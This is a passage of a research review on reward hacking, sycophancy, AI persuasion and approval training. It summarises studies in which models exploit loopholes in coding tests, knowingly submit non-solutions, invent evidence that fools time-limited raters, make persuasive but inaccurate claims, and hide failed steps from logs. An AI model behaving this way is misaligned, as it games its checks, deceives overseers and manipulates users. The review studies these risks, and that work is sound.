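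The finding that larger reward models are safer may not hold across models built in different ways. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, on pairs containing a good answer and an exploit. On average, each preferred the good answer between 68% and 84% of the time, and the largest did worse than several smaller ones on most types of exploit. Sounding sure takes little capability, but it can fool a reward model. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time when the exploit was "hedge stripping", which presumably means deleting an answer's expressions of doubt.

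*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall with training methods that use no separate reward model. It also found that smaller models, and models that training had changed less, relied more on simple features such as length. This is a little evidence for the capability limit's prediction that weaker models use cruder exploits, though preferring long answers is very different from manipulating someone.

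### An exploit that a small model rarely finds

The clearest example of larger models exploiting a flawed reward more comes from programming. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on competition problems and scored each program with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. They measured the intended reward with a complete set of tests, which they did not use in training. They counted a program as an exploit if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and under 10% on the complete ones.

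They also tested whether each model understood the flaw. They showed the model a set of exploits and asked, for each one, whether the program solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and why. The "evaluator score" below is the share of exploits for which the model's replies were clear and specific on all three points, according to two judge models.

| Parameters | Evaluator score after training | Exploit rate after training |
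|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

The 14-billion-parameter model understood how to exploit the flawed tests before it did so often. It could judge whether programs were correct by about step 27 of training, predict what the tests would accept by step 47, and explain how to exploit them by step 103. Sustained exploitation began around step 164. By then, the share of programs that passed the complete tests, which was the intended reward, had peaked at 49%. It later fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the flawed tests reached 86%.

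The model exploited some loopholes before it recognised that it was doing so. At step 40, for example, it used a loophole and described its program as a proper solution. At step 140 it used the same loophole, wrote that this did not solve the problem, and submitted the program because it would pass the tests. This looks like a selected exploit turning into a strategic one. The model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but when Beigi and colleagues removed the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities, the exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points and ordinary coding accuracy barely changed. So the knowledge does seem to contribute to the behaviour.

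When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests partway through training, the exploit rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%, but the evaluator score hardly changed. After they restored the flawed reward, sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A model with a low exploit rate can therefore still resume exploiting quickly if its developers reintroduce the flaw.

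Some of the apparent growth in the table between 7 and 14 billion parameters may come from instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, rather than from size. The 7-billion-parameter figures appear to come from a model without this tuning, whereas the 14-billion-parameter model had it. An instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model from the same family had an evaluator score of 0.74, close to the larger model's 0.78. Beigi and colleagues also list a 32-billion-parameter model in their set-up, but their discussion of size stops at 14 billion.

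Models that understood the flaw better did not always exploit it more often. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest evaluator score, 0.82, but its exploit rate of 48% was lower than those of the other instruction-tuned models of about its size. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the behaviour.

### An exploit that any model can find

With an easier exploit, the trend can reverse. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer questions about images. The models were supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward looked only at the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals, so a model could score well by refusing nearly everything. Another also checked the answer for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged the results:

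| Parameters | Exploit rate, form-only reward | Exploit rate, answer-checking reward | Average change in quality, answer-checking reward (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | +0.48 |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | +0.01 |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | +0.22 |

Larger models exploited less under both rewards, even though they were trained on the flawed reward, as in the programming experiment. Reward quality mattered more than a large increase in capability, since a 4-billion-parameter model with the answer-checking reward exploited slightly less than a 32-billion-parameter model with the form-only reward.

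The results also show that how often a model exploits the reward is a poor guide to how much quality it loses. Under the form-only reward, the 32-billion-parameter model's exploit rate was 57% lower than the smallest model's, but its average loss of quality was only 35% lower (0.64 points instead of 0.98). The judge rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers worse than its answers before reinforcement learning. Most of the loss must have been in answers that the judge did not class as exploits.

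The training method also mattered. Yao and colleagues tested an extreme reward, given only for one exact refusal. With one method, exploitation fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion, while with another it stayed at 67–68%. The models and the judge all came from one family, so the judge may share some of the models' blind spots. But the steady fall with size under the first method is hard to reconcile with a general rule that more capable models exploit a flawed reward more.

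*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) tests language models in four training "games" with built-in loopholes. In one, models grade their own answers with only occasional checks. Many of the models learned to exploit the loopholes, sometimes while their scores on ordinary performance measures held steady or improved. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* adds that in some games the models found an exploit by chance, then used it more once it earned a reward.

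The IBM article also claims that exploits "become more frequent as model capability increases". The paper's abstract doesn't claim this, and the article's wording could mean that a model exploits more as it is trained, not that larger models exploit more. The article describes the learned exploits as broadly generalisable, but the abstract says only that they transfer in "structured but limited" ways. The paper is good evidence that ordinary performance scores can miss exploitation, but weak evidence that exploitation increases with capability.

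### Comparing finished models

Benchmarks usually compare finished models, which were trained differently and are not learning from the benchmark's score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, the biggest of which was an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. The paper measures reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

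All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Those with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. This does not necessarily contradict the programming experiment, where the larger models exploited most, because the gap includes every shortfall, whatever its cause. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is clearly an exploit, but a database whose features work separately and fail together may just be the best program a weak model could write. The gap is therefore a better measure of lost intended reward than of exploitation.

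The loss also depended on the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. If developers give stronger models longer tasks, the loss may not shrink in practice. It also did not reliably shrink when Zhao and colleagues let the agents keep revising their programs against the visible tests, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

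Measurements of finished models conflict on whether sycophancy rises with scale. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an early study by Perez and colleagues, in which larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Shapira and colleagues also say that sycophancy tends to rise with scale, citing that study and two later ones.

In several newer measurements, by contrast, larger models tended to be less sycophantic. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models kept correct answers more reliably when a user disagreed, though users' opinions swayed every model. When larger models abandoned a correct answer, they tended to become more confident, which could make the error more convincing. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy in a few small models that score images of fantasy characters. In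 *SyPS* (2026), the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to social cues, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied so widely that size alone was a poor predictor.

One recent experiment does favour the older view. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), models received wrong hints on 100 hard maths problems. GPT-3.5 never adopted the hint, while the far more capable GPT-5.1 adopted it 8 times. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 adopted the hint 24–32% of the time. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, argues that a model needs considerable ability to connect its working plausibly to a wrong answer.

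That explanation fits the totals better than it fits the transcripts. In the 8 failures, GPT-5.1 worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong and then gave the hinted answer anyway, which requires no elaborate justification. Eight cases are too few to settle whether the explanation is right, but the contrast for GPT-3.5 shows that the same model can look immune to pressure or quite susceptible to it, depending on how hard the problems are.

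### How capability can push both ways

A more capable model can find exploits that a weaker one would miss, but it can also solve more tasks without them. Suppose training selects for an exploit only when the model finds it and cannot solve the task honestly. If a small model fails at 90% of tasks and finds an exploit on 5% of those, its exploit rate is 4.5%. A medium model that fails at 60% and finds an exploit on 80% of those would have a rate of 48%. A large model that fails at 20% and finds an exploit on 95% of those would have a rate of 19%.

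In this example, exploitation rises with capability and then falls. If the exploit is so easy that all three models find it every time, exploitation only falls, from 90% to 60% to 20%. Beigi and colleagues' loopholes required some knowledge of how test programs work, so their models may have been on the rising part of the curve. Refusing to answer requires almost no knowledge, which would explain why exploitation fell from the start in Yao and colleagues' study. Nobody has measured the whole curve in a single experiment, so this reconciliation is plausible but unconfirmed.

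It also understates the risk from capable models, because training can favour an exploit even on tasks that the model can solve. The 14-billion-parameter model stopped solving many problems that it had previously solved. The KL formula suggests why. A model often cannot predict whether an honest attempt will pass, so we can treat "try honestly" and "use the loophole" as two answers, each with its average score. If the loophole always scores 1, honest attempts average 0.8 and β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of using the loophole by e⁴, or about 55. If a more capable model's honest attempts average 0.95, the multiplier is only about 2.7.

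So a more capable model may exploit less because honest work earns it nearly as much reward. But the loophole still earns slightly more, and longer or less restrained training will amplify the effect of that difference. A finished model on a benchmark isn't being trained towards the loophole, and faces similar pressure only if it keeps revising its work against the visible score. This is one reason a comparison of finished models can look reassuring when a training experiment at similar sizes does not.

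### From test programs to people

Coding experiments are popular partly because a complete set of tests can measure the intended reward, at least approximately. Their results only partly apply to influence on people. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's low exploit rate is probably the result that applies least, because exploiting the loopholes required technical knowledge, while flattery does not. A Gemma model of about that size learned from simulated users to please raters in harmful ways.

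Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in some situations that are closer to dealing with people. In one, a customer-service assistant is supposed to end every conversation by sending a link that lets the customer rate it, but it can improve its ratings by withholding the link from angry customers. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota by recording invalid sales. The researchers chose exploits that require little skill, so that differences between models would mostly reflect how readily each one uses them.

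They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that teaches step-by-step reasoning, often on maths and programming problems. The exploitation rate rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. On average, it rose by 301% in the coding tests and 43% in the others. Before this training, some of the models struggled too much with the complicated tasks to reach the exploit at all, so part of the increase may come from improved skill.

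Giving a model more time to reason also raised its exploit rate slightly, though in half of the comparisons the difference was within the margin of error. The exploit rate also seems to depend on the developer. Of the frontier models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, Grok 4 had the highest rate and the two Claude models had the lowest. None of these tests involved changing anyone's mind. Withholding a link from an angry customer affects who gives a rating more than what anyone believes.

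*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence on both reward hacking and persuasion as "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the danger but has serious weaknesses. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use. The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it doesn't show how later ones behave. Even with newer models, though, an experiment with a known loophole and an automatic score differs greatly from an assistant talking to a customer.

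The largest difference between code and people is probably how much reward an honest model can get. A correct program passes the flawed tests as well as the complete ones, so a model that becomes good enough at programming loses no reward by being honest. Honest advice can lose approval however capable the model is, because people tend to prefer advice that takes their side, as Cheng and colleagues found, and sometimes they were in the wrong. A more capable model might lose less approval by telling them so more tactfully, but it might also learn what to leave out.

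## Does selection or model size do more to make answers persuasive?

In a typical persuasion trial, people state an opinion, talk to a model instructed to change it, and then state their opinion again. Some trials also vary the model's size and how its replies are selected, which lets us compare their effects. In the largest trial, selecting among a small model's replies made it more persuasive by roughly as much as fifty times more training computation would have.

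### What moves people's opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The experiments used 19 language models and 707 political positions, on subjects such as healthcare, housing and immigration. Each participant answered three questions to rate their agreement with one position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, then rated their agreement again. The average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average final ratings.

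Developers train their models in different ways, which makes it hard to isolate size. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore took a range of open models, which anyone can download and modify, and trained them all on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. They measured size by the amount of computation used in pretraining, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. The table shows how much each change added to the effect:

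| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more pretraining computation, all models | +1.59 |
| Ten times more pretraining computation, uniformly trained models | +1.83 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Giving the model or its scorer information about the participant | +0.43 |
| Training open models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |
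| Selecting the best of 12 replies, open models | +2.32 |
| Selecting the best of 12 or 20 replies, companies' own models | +0.63 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |

The effect of size looks small here partly because the table reports it per tenfold increase in computation. The largest model in the trial used about 64,000 times more computation than the smallest. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, that comes to about 7.6 points, more than any other effect in the table. But a company that already has one of the largest models can't easily build one ten times larger, while it can change the training or the instructions fairly quickly.

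The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness suggests that further training can matter more than a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI did not publish the details of that training, so we don't know which part of it mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had trained themselves.

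The small effect of personal information is a problem for defenders of a capability limit, who worry about arguments tailored to one reader. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and also tried training on details such as age, education and party. No version increased persuasion by more than one point. However, over months of conversation a chatbot might learn what someone worries about, which is very different from knowing their age and party.

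The benefit of asking for facts may depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found no overall benefit from the same instruction in their first experiment. GPT-4.1 raised the share of people on its side by 17.1 percentage points when simply told to persuade, but by only 12.7 points when told to use information.

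Chen and colleagues also give general capability more credit. On immigration, the models in that experiment raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study with an older model found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion. They conclude that recent gains in capability made models substantially more persuasive. That may be right, but newer models are also trained differently, and the experiments do not separate the effects of capability and training. Grok 4 scored impressively on a very hard academic exam, yet it persuaded the fewest people on immigration and the second fewest on the minimum wage.

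### A small model can write a persuasive message

An earlier experiment suggests why size might stop helping. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten US political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 adults. A model of average size shifted opinion by 5.8 points. Each doubling in the number of parameters added about 0.9 points, so going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added as much persuasion as going from 100 to 200 billion.

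They describe this as sharply diminishing returns and say that the largest models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size. Their trend line shows a larger difference than that, with a tenfold increase in size adding 2.9 points, half the average effect. Direct comparisons between models support their claim better. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models at the time.

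Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for features of the messages that could explain the advantage of larger models. A model's persuasiveness was predicted by whether its messages were coherent, stayed on the subject and argued for the assigned side. Length, readability, and emotional or moral language did not reliably predict it. After controlling for coherence, relevance and arguing for the assigned side, size no longer had a significant effect. The largest models already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, so making them larger could not improve those scores.

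This analysis was exploratory, and writing a single message takes less ability than holding a conversation, in which the model must answer objections. In the later conversation experiments, the uniformly trained models kept getting more persuasive with size. Still, both studies suggest that a model with only modest ability can shift political opinions by several points.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

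The selection method in the 2025 experiments worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which a model had tried to persuade someone, along with that person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be. This was the reward model.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies to the participant's latest message.
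4. The reward model scored each reply, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. After the participant answered, the process started again.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) anticipated this approach, comparing it to having a team of speechwriters and choosing the speech expected to work best on the audience.

This method increased how far Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, shifted opinions from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used an estimated 51 times more pretraining computation. Based on the trend among uniformly trained models, that much extra computation would add about 3.1 points, almost the same as the gain from selection.

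The reward model did not change the small model's weights, so every reply that participants saw was one the small model could already write. This is compatible with the claim that selection can only use a model's existing abilities. But the selected replies were as persuasive as those of a much larger model. If capability limits how persuasive a model can be about politics, the limit for an 8-billion-parameter model is at least as high as the level GPT-4o reached without selection.

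Selecting the best reply at every turn also produces conversations that the model would hardly ever have without selection, even though each individual reply is well within its abilities. If a reply good enough to beat 11 others turns up one time in twelve, a model without the reward model would produce seven such replies in a row about once in 36 million conversations.

However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, and it was this large model that was successfully fine-tuned. The small model did not need to learn which arguments work on people, because the much larger one had already learned this from tens of thousands of conversations. We should therefore be careful with Hackenburg's claim, quoted in University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), that "very small, widely-available models can be fine-tuned" to match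 huge ones.

But a small assistant can benefit from the rater's knowledge of people in approval training too, so the limit on its influence depends on the rater's ability as well as its own.

A more serious gap is that selecting replies during a conversation differs from training a model to produce them unaided. Hackenburg and colleagues did train the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This had no clear effect on persuasion, although a small model may be able to copy a stronger one's tactics. They did not try reinforcement learning against the reward model, which would be the closest match to approval training, so these trials don't show whether persuasion can become a habit the way pleasing raters does.

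Selection also helped the companies' own models much less than the open ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' models gave more consistent replies, which left the reward model with less variety to choose from. GPT-4o may also not have been good enough to spot the best replies from models as capable as itself. Either way, selection did not help more capable models more, although the capability limit would lead us to expect that.

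### Why persuasive answers were less accurate

Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims, meaning statements that someone could check, whether or not they are true. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion.

The extra claims explain only a small part of the reward model's effect. Selection added about 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' replies. At 0.3 points each, those claims would add about 0.35 points, out of the 2.32 points that selection added in total. Unless the extra claims were unusually effective, the reward model must also have favoured something else, such as more relevant claims or a better order.

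Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its verdicts on a sample agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting the most persuasive replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and selection had an average effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

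False claims do not seem to persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that a model making many claims eventually runs out of reliable ones. If so, the inaccuracy is a side effect of searching for persuasive answers, and a reward model that scores only changes in opinion does not penalize it.

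Among the uniformly trained models, larger ones were more accurate. But GPT-4.5, one of the largest models in the trial, had a share of inaccurate claims about 13 percentage points higher than that of the much older GPT-3.5. Greater knowledge can therefore make a persuasive model more accurate, but the way developers train it can cancel the benefit.

### Do models persuade by subtlety or by volume?

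Frontier models can now out-persuade skilled people in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several of these models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses for persuading people. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more.

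The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The coached debaters caught up with the AI only when the researchers made it write at a similar speed and length. Before that, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the new limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

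So the AI was apparently more persuasive than the experts because it could say more, and it didn't need a deeper understanding of the person it was talking to. A small model can also write long replies quickly, but we don't know whether it could fill them with enough relevant claims to beat a champion debater, because Hackenburg and colleagues used only frontier models. Speed doesn't fully explain the AI's persuasiveness, since the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

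The advantage also held for a small but real decision, in which participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an experienced canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence, both compared with a conversation about something else.

Size could still matter for subtler kinds of influence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at adjusting how persuasive its language was when told to. A model with poor control over its tone might struggle to steer someone without being obvious about it. But these trials measured how far opinions moved, not whether participants noticed the methods, so they are much better evidence about the strength of influence than about its subtlety.

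### When does persuasion become manipulation?

Persuasion can be honest, but it becomes manipulation when it bypasses a person's judgement. If a model changes someone's mind about a sugar tax by presenting six accurate and relevant studies, it has helped that person think. If it leaves out a seventh study because mentioning it would make its case less persuasive, it has manipulated them, even though everything it wrote was true.

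The fact-checks counted false claims but not omissions, so they can't show how much of the measured influence was manipulative. They do show that people are poor at protecting themselves from false claims. In the 2026 experiments, whether participants felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

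That last finding matters for approval training. The reward model in the 2025 trial scored changes in opinion, but people who rate ordinary assistants don't. Because users often reward agreement, there is no general reason to expect approval training to produce a model that changes people's minds. There is reason to expect it to produce answers that feel informative. If users rate an answer highly because they think they have learned a lot, and false claims also give them that feeling, training could favour long, confident answers full of unreliable facts. This is an inference from how participants rated their conversations, since nobody in these trials trained a model on those ratings.

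The results may also not carry over to other subjects. Many people have weak opinions about transport policy and may change them more readily than their view of their own marriage. But people asking for personal advice often want to be told what to do, which may make them easier to persuade. The participants were also paid, and few people would otherwise spend nine minutes debating politics with a chatbot. In the version of the 2025 paper accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that weighting their sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education made no substantive difference to the results, but weighting can't correct for a lack of interest in such conversations.

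Most of the change in opinion also fades. In the 2025 trial, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a September 2026 follow-up to the debating experiments, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude's effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months.

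These figures come from one or a few conversations, usually on different issues, whereas people may talk to an assistant about the same problem every day. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations maintain or increase the effect. Even if the effect fades, that offers little protection when someone acts on it right away. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to stop taking their medication may change their mind within a month, but they may already be ill by then.

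## When does selected steering escape the people checking it?

Participants in the persuasion trials were poor at noticing inaccurate claims, but nobody had asked them to look for any, as raters are supposed to do. If a capability limit protects people, raters should be able to catch a weak model's manipulation and should struggle only with a capable model's. But in the most direct test so far, which used fairly small models, people paid to find errors approved many more wrong answers after approval training than before it.

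### Three minutes with a long passage

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Correctness could be checked without relying on hurried raters, because several people had settled the reading questions with no time limit and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

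The researchers could therefore compare three rewards that most experiments can't separate: correctness, which was the intended reward; human approval, which was the verdict of a person with limited time; and a proxy reward, which automatically imitated human approval. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models as proxies, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbot answers.

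For programming, they first watched how their raters worked. The raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so they gave the proxy reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests. This proxy correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for true correctness. Two raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63, so the proxy predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater did.

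The raters were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students who knew Python well. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program. They could consult the passage or run the program, they earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether the model had already been through approval training. The table shows how their verdicts changed:

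| Task and proxy reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the first row, raters also seem to have approved fewer right answers. Assuming correctness stayed exactly the same, about 11 more of every 100 answers would have been wrong and approved, and about 5 fewer would have been right and approved.

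Laziness doesn't explain why raters made more mistakes with the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes with both the original and the trained model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. A few gullible people don't explain the increase either, since between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes.

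### What changed in the answers

Before approval training, many of the wrong arguments in the reading task were easy to spot. The model invented quotations that had little to do with the question, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was relevant and the model defended the same answer throughout. Its logical errors were also harder to notice. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

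The programs changed in a similar way. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, its wrong programs could pass all of a rater's tests, were harder to read, and contained fewer of the errors raters look for first. One rater was certain a program was correct after it passed four tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set.

Selection can explain these changes without any foresight. Programs that failed the easiest tests got no reward, so training removed the errors that easy tests reveal but did not select against the others. Raters who relied on easy tests then found no faults in the programs.

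Wen and colleagues also ran a comparison in which training rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that raters approved increased much less than under the proxy rewards. Approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, this training rewarded the right choice but not a good explanation, so raters often said they were unsure. The comparison suggests that the flawed scores, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the damage.

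*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern by measuring the language of the answers. After RLHF, the share of a model's answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. But on the Marketplace benchmark, the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading someone with true statements). This supports the idea that approval can rise while honesty falls, though counting such phrases does not show how many people they would fool.

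### Could the model have answered honestly?

Part of the reading result may come from faults in the experiment, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 word-pieces, though the average passage had about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all.

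So the model usually had to guess, and the reward model could score only how plausible the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the training for the general reward model, this time using a newer answerer, giving both models the full passages and letting the answerer reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, but it may not explain why the original model got slightly worse.

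Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real raters often lack the full picture. That fairly describes many raters, but a developer would normally try to give the model enough information to answer correctly, and the original paper did not mention the cuts. The reading result is weak evidence about carefully run training, but better evidence of what selection does when neither the model nor its scorer can tell which answers are correct.

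The programming result has less serious problems. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that training with the faults corrected. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

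The corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues partly contradicts the claim that more capable answerers are harder to check. With a better model and enough information, training favoured right answers because the model now produced some that could be rewarded. But the improved model still got 28% of questions wrong. The researchers did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would have caught those errors more or less often than the original model's.

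### The gap between answerer and rater

The raters in the reading task had too little time, but they were not less intelligent than a model with 7 billion parameters. A passage of 5,000 word-pieces is about 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and the raters had three minutes. People with no time limit had answered the same questions well enough to provide the official answers.

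Whether manipulation escapes notice depends on the gap between what the answerer can make look right and what a particular rater can check. This gap may widen when the answerer is more capable, or when the rater has less time, knows less about the subject or has a poorer view of what the model did. It can also depend on the tactic. For example, the automatic judge that filtered out the booking assistant's lies missed many of its gentle nudges.

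Many ordinary users are less able to check answers than Wen and colleagues' raters. They may spend a few seconds on a thumbs-up, they earn nothing for being right, and they often ask a question because they don't know the answer. The nurse who wanted advice on a covering letter could have found the missing registration by rereading the advertisement, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may have no practical way to check.

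Wen and colleagues used one size of model for each task and did not compare raters of differing skill. Their results show that a fairly small model can mislead competent people under some conditions. They do not show how quickly the problem grows as models become more capable, or how much it would help to give raters ten more minutes.

### What the rater cannot see

More time doesn't help raters judge events they never see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses approval training in which the rater sees only part of what happened. In one example, an assistant has a job with two steps, and the rater judges it from a log. After finishing the first step, the assistant can stop, attempt the second step and record the result, or attempt it in a way that keeps any failure out of the log. If the log doesn't mention the second step, the rater can't tell whether the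 assistant skipped it or failed at it and hid the failure.

Suppose stopping is worth 0, an openly recorded failure −5, and a hidden failure −(5 + r), where r is an extra penalty for hiding it. Let p be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability that a silent log conceals a failure. The rater will then value a silent log at

−p(5 + r).

A success looks the same in both cases, so only failures matter to the comparison. Hiding a failure scores better than recording it when −p(5 + r) is greater than −5, which means

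p < 5/(5 + r).

If r is 5, which makes a hidden failure twice as bad as an open one, training favours hiding failures unless the rater is at least 50% sure that a silent log conceals one. If r is 15, the threshold falls to 25%. If r is 0, meaning the rater doesn't mind concealment, training favours hiding failures unless the rater is certain. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the learned behaviour changed exactly where this formula predicts.

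The formula has no term for the assistant's capability. The assistant only has to be able to hide failures, and the 8-billion-parameter model that concealed failed bookings shows that this takes little capability. A more capable model might find more ways to leave something out, but whether training rewards them would still depend on how suspicious the rater is and how little the rater can see.

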